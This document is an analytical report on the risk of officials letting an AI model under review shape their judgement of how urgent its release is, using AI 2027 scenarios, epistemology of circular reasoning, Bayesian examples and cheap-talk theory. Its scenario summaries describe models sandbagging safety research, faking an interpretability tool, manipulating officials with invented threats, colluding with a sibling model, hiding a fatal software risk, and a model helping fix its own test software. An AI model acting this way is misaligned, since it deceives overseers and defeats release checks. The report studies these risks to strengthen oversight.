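# Relying on an AI model under review to judge how urgent its own release is

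## The situation and the scenarios that describe it

Before a company releases a powerful new AI model, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough. That decision depends partly on tests of the model and partly on a judgment about the harm a delay would do, because waiting can hold back a useful product, leave a security hole open or let a competitor pull ahead. AI models can now write analyses on both points. An official might therefore be convinced by a briefing that delay is too dangerous and clear the release, even though the briefing was written by the model under review or a closely related one.

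As of December 2026, the full situation is hypothetical, but parts of it resemble things that already happen. Developers use their own models in safety testing, and officials and company heads argue in public about the downsides of delay. Writers on AI risk have described the full situation, or something close to it, in fiction and thought experiments.

In this report, the model under review is the one whose release is in question, and the developer is the company that built it. A sibling model has the same developer and much of the same training, so the term includes predecessors and smaller or specialised variants. The official is whoever can let a release go ahead or hold it back. The official can be a civil servant, a minister or a member of a joint committee, and is sometimes an executive of the developer.

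A release gate is a check that a model must pass before it goes into wider use, whether inside the company, in a government or among the public. Gates inside a company are easy to overlook. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of the next few years of AI, imagines a company that has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. The company counts only release to outsiders as deployment, so the British government learns nothing about the most important models, which the company uses only internally.

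An official deciding whether to release a model has to consider both safety and urgency. A safety judgement is the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release, and an urgency judgement is the conclusion that delaying the release would do serious harm. Neither implies the other, since a model can be safe when its release isn't urgent, or dangerous when delay would also be harmful. In practice, though, the urgency judgement influences the safety judgement. Someone who believes that a rival will take the lead in two months will accept weaker evidence of safety than someone who believes they have a year to spare.

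People also make urgency arguments without AI models. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal "The risk of not being first is high" when he took charge of a new federal task force on AI. The Business Times reports in *‘Beyond our control’* that Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. He said this while announcing such a delay, so a developer can feel the pressure and still wait.

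A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A misaligned model might benefit more from an early release than the people who release it. If so, officials who ask it how urgent the release is may not know that it has an interest in the answer.

### Who decides on a release

In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, the developer still decides when to release a model, although since June 2026 the federal government has shown that it can intervene. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Formally, the government's role is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury explains, developers would be able to give the government access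 to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models the scheme covers. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after the date of the order, however, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a preview for selected partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), regards this as licensing in practice. The think tank is a severe critic of the administration, but the sequence of events is not in doubt. Its vice president for technology policy, Adam Conner (2026), noted in October in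 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had still not published the framework. State laws also require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois requires independent audits, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but these duties do not include obtaining state approval for a release.

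Officials have few resources for forming their own view of a model. The Commerce Department's testing centre has 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the President in September have agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. They aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. These reports don't describe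 any official asking a model whether to release it, but someone in an office that is short of staff and under pressure to move fast might do so.

### Three roles a model can play

A model can shape the decision most directly by writing the threat analysis. An official asks it how far behind a foreign developer is, what that developer would do if it took the lead, or how many attacks a new defensive tool would prevent in the next quarter. The official then uses the answers to judge how urgent the release is. These answers are hard to check because they concern secret programmes and future events.

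A model can also help run its own safety tests. It may write test problems, grade transcripts, search logs for signs of deception or summarise the results for the people who sign off. A slanted contribution here makes the model look safer than it is, but doesn't change the official's idea of how much time there is.

Officials may also use a model as an everyday tool to condense intelligence reports, draft memos and rehearse the objections that a sceptical colleague will raise. No single document contains the model's opinion, but it influences the decision through which report it puts first in a digest, which caveat it drops from a summary and which objection it fails to raise. An official who has drafted with the same assistant for a year may think of it as they would a word processor, and not list it among the sources of a decision.

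The roles need different remedies. A rule that bars a model from grading its own tests does not stop it from shaping the threat analysis the minister reads. Requiring a human author for that analysis does little if the author writes it with the model's help.

### A race with one leading company

The fullest account of how the roles could come together is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its five authors wrote it as a narrative, asking at each step what would happen next. The steps cover a few months each at first and single months later. They concede that much of it is guesswork. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median forecast was later. The story splits at one decision into two endings, and the relevant one here is the ending in which the race continues.

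The leading American developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain, builds a series of models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails it. By September 2027 Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and it is misaligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the misalignment to training that mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training aimed at honesty, but outside a narrow domain where claims could be checked, the training process could not distinguish honest claims from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 came to like success and progress in AI, and to see everything else as an irritating constraint. An estimate of what a foreign laboratory is secretly building is far outside the domain where claims could be checked, so on this account the training gave Agent-4 no firm habit of honesty about it.

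Agent-4's overseers catch it. Its predecessor, Agent-3, notices that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been putting some of its ability into doing that research badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover that its work doesn't explain. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo and ask the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. A whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees.

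The committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally, a release gate of a kind that outsiders seldom see. The worried researchers ask for a complete stop. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence of misalignment is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both unlikely. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain then applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem.

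People make the case from urgency throughout this vote. Agent-4 gains from the outcome and already runs much of the company's daily business and its cybersecurity, but in this scene it supplies neither the two-month figure nor the argument built on it. The vote shows that an urgency judgement can override a doubtful safety judgement without an AI adviser taking part, so a ban on AI-written advice would not have changed the result.

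In November Agent-5 succeeds Agent-4. It has read the company's internal messages and email, and it knows what evidence would make the committee stop. It makes sure none appears and produces evidence that will earn it more trust, including a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are benign. This is an extreme case of a model helping with its own safety tests, and it corrupts the safety judgement. Agent-5 has less to do to influence the urgency judgement, since the committee already believes that China is close behind. It presents prototypes and vivid illustrations of what it could achieve with more autonomy, up to a decisive win in the arms race, and the committee grants it that autonomy.

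DeepCent has meanwhile fallen further behind, from two months to three, and China's leader, frightened by his own safety researchers, offers large concessions in return for a pause. "Why stop when we are winning?" OpenBrain's leaders ask the President. In October they said they had to continue because they might lose the lead, and in November they say they have to continue because they hold it. Since they still judge the release urgent after their reason for urgency has reversed, the judgement probably never depended on that reason. A human committee can make this mistake just as easily when nobody is deceiving it.

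By December, cabinet members, leading members of Congress and military commanders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. Within a few months it will be a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. It exerts influence by adjusting its advice and by trading small favours among politicians.

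Later still, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building new weapons, and the military speeds up Agent-5's deployment in response. The officials are relying on a threat analysis written by the model that would gain the wider role, and they conclude from it that they cannot wait. Meanwhile, the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same thing about the United States. This is worse than a simple lie, because if each side arms in response to its own AI's warning, both warnings start to come true. An analyst in Washington who checked Agent-5's claim against satellite pictures some months later could find real Chinese weapons and conclude that Agent-5 had been right all along.

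So the famous vote is not an example of officials relying on the model under review to judge urgency. Agent-5's management of the committee's evidence comes close, but its main target is the committee's judgement of safety. The military passage is a full example of officials getting their sense of urgency from the model.

### A race with several companies

A follow-up scenario from early 2026, developed with the AI Futures Project's team, changes two of the starting conditions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each about a month behind. Agent-4 fights back when its developer begins to suspect it, whereas in the gentler ending of *AI 2027* it is shut down without resisting.

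Competition at home first weakens the gates. Executives who want more time to fix faults lose the argument to colleagues who say the first company on the market will attract the money for the next data centre. One of the resulting products rewrites software for a hospital network and removes a safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model had identified the risk and hidden it from the engineers.

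When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, having a competing model helps. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to examine each other. The Department of Energy supervises and isolates the copies it uses from other copies of the same models so that they cannot collude. In a week the two models run hundreds of tests. Agent-4 has already cleaned its own logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3 wherever it can, so the human scientists get ambiguous evidence. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President shuts it down.

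A second opinion from a competitor's model helps somewhat with that decision, although the competitor has its own reasons to find fault. The existence of Elara-3 probably matters at least as much. In the one-leader story, stopping Agent-4 means falling back on a much weaker model while China catches up. If a competitor has a nearly equal model, the country gives up far less by stopping. A judgement of urgency always concerns one particular model, and it is weaker when another model can do the same work.

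The closest case to this problem happens in China. DeepCent has stolen a copy of Agent-4 and must decide, after reading the American test results, whether to keep using it. Its researchers ask their own model, Deep-1, to help interpret the results. Deep-1 is secretly working with Agent-4 and nudges them towards doubt, until most of the experts are unsure and lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two American models. DeepCent freezes Agent-4 anyway, in part because Deep-1 has become nearly as capable. Deep-1 biases the researchers' judgement of safety rather than urgency, but the case is still relevant to anyone hoping to consult an outside model. DeepCent made Deep-1 by adapting a stolen copy of Agent-2, one of Agent-4's predecessors, so a model that could look like an outside adviser was related to the model under review.

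### The confined AI that argues for its release

The worry that an AI might persuade someone to release it is older than any of these stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, turned it into a game in 2002. One player acted as an AI on a sealed computer, and the other, the gatekeeper, could release it by agreeing to. The gatekeeper began the game certain that no argument would make him agree. The two communicated only by text, for at least two hours. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won his first two games. In three later games with more money at stake, he won once and lost twice. He has never published the transcripts, so nobody outside the games knows whether he used an argument from urgency. The five games show that a human playing an AI can persuade some volunteers to release it, but they don't show how often officials would agree to release an AI.

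Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom treated the idea more systematically in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They studied an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and reviewed possible ways to control one. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The danger remains because its answers have to reach people, who can act on them.

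An official reading a threat analysis is closer to the Oracle's user than to Yudkowsky's gatekeeper. The gatekeeper knows that every message comes from the party that wants to leave, while the official has asked about something else, such as a foreign weapons programme, and the answer bears on the release only indirectly. The gatekeeper also loses nothing by refusing for two hours, whereas delaying a real release has drawbacks that an honest adviser would mention too. But officials can sleep on the question, ask a colleague, send for other evidence and put the matter to a vote, none of which the game allows.

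### What the stories assume

Each story depends on conditions that may not hold.

| Story | Who argues that waiting is dangerous | What the story must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, the vote on Agent-4 | Researchers and executives | A lead of two months is decisive; the evidence of misalignment stays inconclusive; no treaty is within reach |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 as adviser | Company leaders, then Agent-5 itself | The model has lasting aims of its own; it reads officials better than colleagues do; its monitors are too weak or on its side; officials have no separate view of the rival |
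| The scenario with several companies | Executives, and later the White House | Rival models can examine each other usefully; misaligned models from two countries can strike a secret bargain; the government acts within weeks |
| The AI-box game | The confined AI | One person can open the gate; text alone is enough to persuade that person |

The value of a two-month lead depends almost entirely on how fast AI research is moving. In the story, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, so a two-month lead is worth more than eight years of progress at an ordinary speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. If they are right, few releases will be so urgent that a few more weeks of testing would lose anything decisive.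 An official who accepts the urgency argument therefore also accepts a forecast about the speed of research, perhaps without noticing, and that forecast may also come from the model under review.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both abilities are central to what Agent-5 does in the scenario. Newer experiments cast some doubt on the prediction about persuasion. But it doesn't take superhuman persuasion to convince a reader who is already inclined to believe the threat analysis. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that winning over the committee was not particularly difficult, since its members had decided months earlier that things were probably fine.

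Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI's powers grow rapidly in the story while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He thought people would have their own AI helpers to warn them of manipulation. This is a good objection to the picture of helpless officials facing a single brilliant adviser, but it works only if the helper does not share the adviser's faults. An official could wrongly believe in good faith that the two are independent, as the descent of Deep-1 from a stolen Agent-2 shows.

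The assumption that the model has lasting aims and the patience to pursue them is probably the most contested. AI 2027 labels its account of what goes on inside such models as speculation. It describes Agent-4's scheming as very likely to go undetected, but expresses uncertainty about how far Agent-4 would need to go in deceiving its makers. A sceptic who rejects the idea of a scheming model still has reason to worry about the threat analysis. Earlier in the story, Agent-1 has a simpler fault, which is that it tells researchers what they want to hear. A model with that habit and no plan, working for officials who already fear a rival, would give them reasons to hurry.

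Officials in real governments can also consult intelligence services, allied governments and outside experts about a rival's weapons. The military passage is believable only if Agent-5 has reached those sources too, or if officials have stopped consulting them. The story makes this plausible by giving Agent-5 to nearly every senior official before Chinese weapons come up. If the military had estimated those weapons before Agent-5 arrived, or kept one group of analysts working without it, officials would have had an independent estimate to compare with Agent-5's warning.

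## Why the reasoning is circular, and what that does to the evidence

An official who has no such independent estimate, and who skips a release gate because the model under review warns against delay, is reasoning in a circle. The argument against doing this is short:

1. The gate exists because nobody yet knows whether the model is trustworthy.
2. The model's report that delay is dangerous is good evidence only if the model is trustworthy.
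3. So the report cannot, on its own, justify skipping the gate.

The argument applies only when the official's confidence in the danger comes from the model. It doesn't show that the model's report is false or weaken any other grounds the official may have for believing it.

The reasoning is circular only when the release gate is meant to find out whether the model is misaligned or deceptive. A developer might instead test whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and an entirely honest model could fail that test. An official with good reason to trust the model's word could rely on its threat analysis without circularity, even while the pathogen question was unresolved.

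### Reid's honest man and Roxanne's fuel gauge

The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. An honest man and a liar will both say they are honest. Reid was attacking attempts to prove by reasoning that human reasoning is reliable, but his remark applies to any witness.

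*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gave the fault its modern name and takes sense perception as its main case. Suppose you want to show that people's senses are reliable, so you collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, check each one, and find that 97 per cent are true. But to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, you have to look, ask someone else who looked, or study a photograph, which also means looking. If someone kept asking why you believed your premises, you would eventually have to answer that the senses are reliable. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, which is less crude than including the conclusion among the premises.

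A memo based on a model's threat analysis can hide the same circular reasoning. It might state that a rival is two months behind and would misuse a lead, so the company should release now, without mentioning whether the model is trustworthy. But if a colleague asks why the official believes the two-month figure, the answer is that the model worked it out. If the colleague then asks why that is good enough, the only answer left is that the model is trustworthy.

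The person in the goldfinch case concludes that their senses are reliable, while the official concludes only that there is no time to find out whether the model is reliable. The official's conclusion sounds more modest, which may make it easier to accept. But its practical effect is much the same, because everyone who uses the model after release will be treating it as trustworthy.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example of this kind of reasoning in 2000. Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge works, but she has never checked it. Titelbaum notes in *Tell Me You Love Me* that she has no justification for believing either that the gauge is reliable or that it isn't. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. But she has never looked in the tank, and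 a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record. Vogel called this bootstrapping, and Titelbaum calls it a no-lose investigation, meaning one that can support its conclusion but could never have counted against it.

A government office could fall into this circular reasoning over a year without noticing. It might ask the model every month how far behind the rival is and file the answers, which someone later cites as twelve months of consistent estimates. If everything the office knows about the rival came through the model, the file shows only that the model's answers were consistent.

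Stewart Cohen, another philosopher, argued that the problem arises for any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. If Roxanne can learn from the gauge on the first day that her tank is full, it is hard to explain why she may not combine her readings into a proof that the gauge works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that avoiding this requires a stricter rule than Cohen's, under which people must know that a source is reliable before they rely on it, and must know this independently of anything they learned from the source. Release gates roughly follow this order by requiring tests before people rely on a model, whereas an official who skips the gate on the model's advice relies on the model before those tests are done.

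### How much circularity philosophers accept

Under the strict rule, people may not rely on any source until they have shown it to be reliable. They therefore need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second, and they soon run out of sources. For this reason, several philosophers, including Alston, have defended some circular arguments.

Alston reasoned that a belief formed by looking might be justified simply because it arose from experience in the normal way, provided there was no strong reason to reject it. In that case, nobody has to prove first that the senses are reliable. A person can use these justified beliefs as premises to reach a justified belief that the senses are reliable. But he conceded that such an argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who doubts the source of the beliefs, since that person won't accept the premises.

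Alston later added a worry about crystal balls, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A crystal-ball gazer can also compile a record of successes by using the ball to check the ball. Telling people that this record is good evidence if the ball is reliable gives them "a stone instead of bread", because they ask about reliability to separate the sources they can trust from those they can't. Officials deciding whether to release a model are trying to make the same distinction. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity? (2016)* argues that Alston's tolerant view has more serious drawbacks than even he believed.

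Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, tentatively rejects all such arguments. He compares them to smelling milk when you have a cold. The milk smells fine to you whether it is fresh or sour, so the smell gives you no reason to think it is fresh. Similarly, a misaligned model that wanted to be released could write a convincing threat analysis whether or not there was a threat. But the official is in a slightly better position than the person with the cold, because an aligned model would probably have written a different analysis if there were no threat, and the official may think the model is probably aligned. The analysis therefore carries some information, and how much depends on these probabilities.

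Michael Bergmann, a philosopher who defends some circular beliefs, holds that circularity is malignant when people doubt the source enough to withhold judgement, or ought to, and benign otherwise. In an example of his that Bondy quotes, a juror doubts whether a witness named Hank is trustworthy. A second juror mentions overhearing Hank claim to be trustworthy, and the first juror declares the matter settled. Bergmann agrees that the first juror's reasoning is absurd.

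*Epistemic circularity squared? (2006)* notes Bergmann's concession that circular beliefs cannot answer a person's doubts about their own faculties. He adds that people rarely need an answer, because they don't have such doubts. This is plausible for eyesight but not for a new AI model at a release gate, because the gate is there for a model that people are withholding judgement about. The same problem applies to an official who feels no doubt, because on Bergmann's account it is enough that they ought to.

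Bondy thinks Bergmann's distinction between people with and without doubts makes no difference, and that even a person without doubts should reject a circular argument. Their dispute is about people who have no reason to doubt. Alston, Bergmann and Bondy all agree that a circular argument is useless to someone who does doubt, so an official who doubts the model under review doesn't need to resolve that dispute.

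### Two defences of the official

The reasoning is circular even though the model's report is about a foreign laboratory and not about the model itself. Roxanne's gauge measures fuel, not its own accuracy, and her reasoning is still circular. Similarly, if Hank had testified about where the defendant was on the night of the crime instead of vouching for himself, a juror who doubted his honesty would have just as much reason to doubt that testimony. If anything, a report on another subject is more dangerous than a model's claim about itself. Most officials would reject a model's claim to be honest as proof of its honesty, but they might not notice that they need the same trust to accept its estimate of a rival's computing power.

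This defence works better when officials can check the model's claim without trusting the model. If it reports a flaw in widely used software and government engineers reproduce the flaw, the evidence no longer depends on the model's word. But the model may have chosen which flaws to mention, so a set of true findings can still give a false overall impression. Officials also can't check claims about secret programmes or future events this way, because there is nothing to reproduce.

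A more philosophical defence is that everyone relies on sources whose reliability is unproven. Alston calls a source of belief basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic. On this defence, if officials may trust their own eyes without a non-circular proof of reliability, they may also trust a model without one.

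Officials can check an AI model without relying on it, which they can't do with their own senses. They can test it on problems whose answers they already know, compare its forecasts with what happened, study its internal activity and ask people who have never used it. Such independent checks get harder as an office hands more of its work to models. If the model under review or a related one writes the tests, grades them and condenses the intelligence reports, the office may lose the ability to check the model without relying on it.

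The argument against skipping the gate requires only a source whose errors don't depend on whether the model is misaligned, which is what the gate is meant to test. The official could object that nobody has proved the defence ministry's human analysts reliable either, and they have certainly made mistakes. They may misjudge a rival badly, but if they work without the model, they are no more likely to do so when it is misaligned. The difference is easiest to see with numbers.

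### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned (M) and a 20 per cent chance that delay would be dangerous (D). Neither makes the other more likely. An aligned model reports "urgent" with probability 0.9 when delay would be dangerous and 0.1 when it wouldn't. A misaligned model always reports "urgent", because that makes its release more likely.

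In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such decisions, the model is misaligned in 100. It reports "urgent" in all 100, although delay is dangerous in only 20. In the other 900, the model is aligned. Delay is dangerous in 180 of these, and the model reports "urgent" in 162 of those. Delay is harmless in the remaining 720, and the model wrongly reports "urgent" in 72 of them. Of the 334 urgent reports in total, delay is dangerous in 182 (54 per cent), and the model is misaligned in 100 (30 per cent).

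So the report is evidence that delay is dangerous, raising the probability from 0.20 to 0.54. But it also raises the probability that the model is misaligned from 0.10 to 0.30, because a misaligned model is more likely than an aligned one to send such a report. An official who notices only the first change will feel strong pressure to release the model.

To compare the two changes, let L_M be the harm from releasing a misaligned model and L_D the harm from waiting when delay is dangerous. For simplicity, assume that waiting prevents the first harm completely and that releasing prevents the second. The expected harm from release is then P(M) × L_M, and the expected harm from waiting is P(D) × L_D. Release is better only if

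L_M / L_D < P(D) / P(M).

Before the report, the right-hand side is 0.20 / 0.10, or 2.0, so the official should release if releasing a misaligned model would do less than twice the harm of a dangerous delay. After the report, it is 182 / 100, or about 1.8. The model's warning against waiting has slightly weakened the case for release. If the official believes that releasing a misaligned model would be 1.9 times as harmful as a dangerous delay, the warning changes the better choice from release to waiting.

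If the "urgent" report comes instead from an independent source with the same error rates as the aligned model, the chance that delay is dangerous rises to 0.69 and the chance of misalignment stays at 0.10, so the threshold rises to 6.9.

| What the official has heard | Chance that delay is dangerous | Chance that the model is misaligned | Release is better if L_M / L_D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
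| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| "Urgent" from the model under review, if a misaligned model always says so | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| "Urgent" from the model under review, if a misaligned model says so half the time | 0.61 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| "Urgent" from an independent source | 0.69 | 0.10 | 6.9 |

Even with a threshold of 6.9, someone who thinks a misaligned model could do a hundred times as much harm as a dangerous delay should still wait. But a longer test might catch only some misaligned models. If it caught half of them, every threshold in the table would double and the order of the rows would stay the same.

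### When a report counts in favour of release

The example follows a general rule. By Bayes' theorem, the new threshold equals the old one multiplied by a single fraction:

P(D | urgent) / P(M | urgent) = [P(urgent | D) / P(urgent | M)] × [P(D) / P(M)].

The report therefore supports release only if the official expects to hear "urgent" more often when delay is dangerous than when the model is misaligned, that is, if P(urgent | D) is greater than P(urgent | M). In the example, P(urgent | D) is 0.91, because the aligned model sometimes misses a real danger, and P(urgent | M) is 1. The fraction is slightly below one, so the threshold falls.

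The third row of the table assumes instead that a misaligned model says "urgent" only half the time, whether or not delay is dangerous. Some misaligned models might have aims that don't depend on this release, or might hold back to avoid suspicion. Under this assumption, the fraction becomes 0.86 / 0.5 and the threshold rises to 3.4. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even rate is 0.9, the same as the aligned model's rate when there is a real danger. An "urgent" report counts in favour of release if a misaligned model's rate is below 0.9, and against it if the rate is higher.

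Surprisingly, this break-even point doesn't depend on how likely misalignment was at the start. Suppose the official is 99 per cent sure that the model is aligned. After an "urgent" report from a model that would always say so if misaligned, the chance that delay is dangerous rises to 0.67, nearly as high as it would after the same report from an independent source. Yet the threshold falls from 20 to 18. A threshold of 18 may be high enough to justify release, but then the justification comes from the official's earlier confidence in the model, and the report has added nothing to it. That confidence is well founded if it came from real tests, but if it came from months of pleasant experience with the model's memos, the official is in Roxanne's position.

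So much depends on how often a misaligned model would call its own release urgent, which nobody knows. An official can guess, but a good guess would need evidence about how misaligned models behave, and a release gate exists partly to produce that kind of evidence.

The arithmetic also applies to a model that isn't scheming. If we count Agent-1's habit of telling people what they want to hear as a form of misalignment, the probabilities are the same for a worried official. But releasing such a model might do far less harm than releasing a schemer, so L_M would be smaller and release would be easier to justify.

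More reports of the same kind can make matters worse. Suppose the official asks about three unrelated dangers of delay, each with a prior chance of 0.20, and the model answers "urgent" to all three. An aligned model would report "urgent" about any one of them only 26 per cent of the time, so three alarms would be unusual, whereas a misaligned model would always report "urgent". The chance of misalignment is therefore 0.30 after one alarm, 0.62 after two and 0.86 after three. The chance that the first danger is real rises to 0.54 after the first alarm, then falls to 0.39 after the second and 0.27 after the third. An official who takes each alarm at face value will nevertheless feel three times the pressure to release.

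This calculation assumes that the dangers are unrelated. If a single event, such as a rival's sudden progress, caused all three, an aligned model would often raise three alarms together, and the official should be less suspicious. D and M may also be connected. A developer in a close race might cut corners in training, which would make the model more likely to be misaligned in the same situations where delay is dangerous. The general rule still holds in that case, but the break-even point of 0.9 no longer applies.

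### What an interested adviser can convey

The example stipulates what a misaligned model would say, but economists have studied what an adviser with a stake in the decision would choose to say. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed an expert who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't. The expert sends a message that the decision-maker can't verify, and sending it doesn't in itself help or hurt the expert. Economists now call this cheap talk. The expert and the decision-maker want similar but not identical things, and both know how large the difference is.

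Suppose the true urgency of a release lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants the response to match the true urgency, and the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the official believed whatever number the adviser reported, the adviser would gain by adding 0.1 to the true one. The official would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the adviser would add more, and precise figures would soon lose their meaning.

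The adviser can still communicate broad categories. With a gap of 0.1, the most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. On hearing "high", the official responds with 0.65, the middle of that range, whether the truth is 0.35 or 0.95. The boundary is at 0.3 because an adviser there would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from the two available responses, 0.15 and 0.65. As the gap grows, the categories get cruder. Once it reaches 0.25, no message conveys any information, and the official does best to ignore the adviser.

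A misaligned model that wants to be released regardless of the facts is well past that point, and the official doesn't know whether the adviser is such a model or an honest one. This uncertainty also hurts honest models, because an aligned model might know that delay would be disastrous and still be unable to say anything that a misaligned model couldn't say equally well. A longer report, a more confident tone or a vivid scenario won't help, because a misaligned model can produce these as easily as an aligned one. The model has to offer something harder to fake, usually a claim that the official can check.

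Crawford and Sobel assume a strategic adviser who foresees how the official will respond. Today's models may not be like that. Much of what a model writes about urgency could be habit from training rather than an attempt to influence its own release. Its reports might then be more informative than the theory predicts, but an official would need independent evidence about the model to know this.

### When a model advises against its own release

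People give extra weight to testimony that harms the witness. For roughly the same reason, the US Federal Rules of Evidence let courts hear some second-hand statements that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. By this logic, a model's claim that there is plenty of time for more testing might deserve more trust than a claim that there is none.

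The worked example supports this strongly, but only by assuming that misaligned models always report "urgent". A report of "not urgent" can then come only from an aligned model, so the chance of misalignment falls to zero and the chance that delay is dangerous falls to about 0.03. With no risk of misalignment, even a 3 per cent chance of a dangerous delay is enough to favour release, so reporting "not urgent" gets the model released. A misaligned model that foresaw this would also report "not urgent", making the assumption false.

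The example gives a more sensible result if a misaligned model reports "urgent" only half the time. A report of "not urgent" then lowers the chance of misalignment from 0.10 to 0.07 and the chance that delay is dangerous from 0.20 to 0.04. The threshold falls from 2.0 to about 0.6, so the report is a reason to wait.

Whether advice to wait goes against the model's interest depends on how officials respond. A misaligned model takes a risk by giving this advice if they respond with another three months of rigorous tests, but not if they admire its honesty and shorten the tests. Officials can therefore reasonably follow a model's advice to wait, but they shouldn't count that advice in the model's favour when they next consider release.

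It can also be hard to tell where a model's interest lies. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's power comes from its use inside the company, so it could have advised against a public launch without giving up much. A model that urges delaying its replacement may be protecting its own position. Developers may also train a model to sound modest about its own safety. It will then recommend caution whatever the facts are, so its recommendation will provide almost no evidence about them.

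A model's confession is most useful when it includes something people can check. If a model reports that it behaves differently when it detects a test, and describes a prompt that triggers the change, engineers can try the prompt. If the behaviour appears, they have found a fault, whatever the model's reason for reporting it. If it doesn't appear, the model was wrong about itself or misled them, and either is worth knowing before a release.

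## Models that help review themselves or their siblings

Engineers can try out a prompt from a model's confession without trusting the model, but someone still has to build the tests, read the logs and write up the results. Anthropic increasingly gives this work to its own models, sometimes including the model under review. The published cases concern safety judgements, and no one in them asks a model whether its own release is urgent. But they show how a model can help produce the evidence used to judge it. An official who wants a second opinion on an alarming threat analysis may well turn to a sibling of the model that wrote it.

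### Opus 4.6 and its own test software

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the report that describes its tests and Anthropic's reasons for releasing it, staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. This infrastructure is the software that sets the test problems, records what the model does and calculates a score. Suppose a test of dangerous skills keeps crashing and a tired engineer asks the model to repair it. If the repaired test runs, the engineer will probably accept the change, even if the software now misses some of the model's successes.

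Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the software designed to measure its capabilities. It didn't think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

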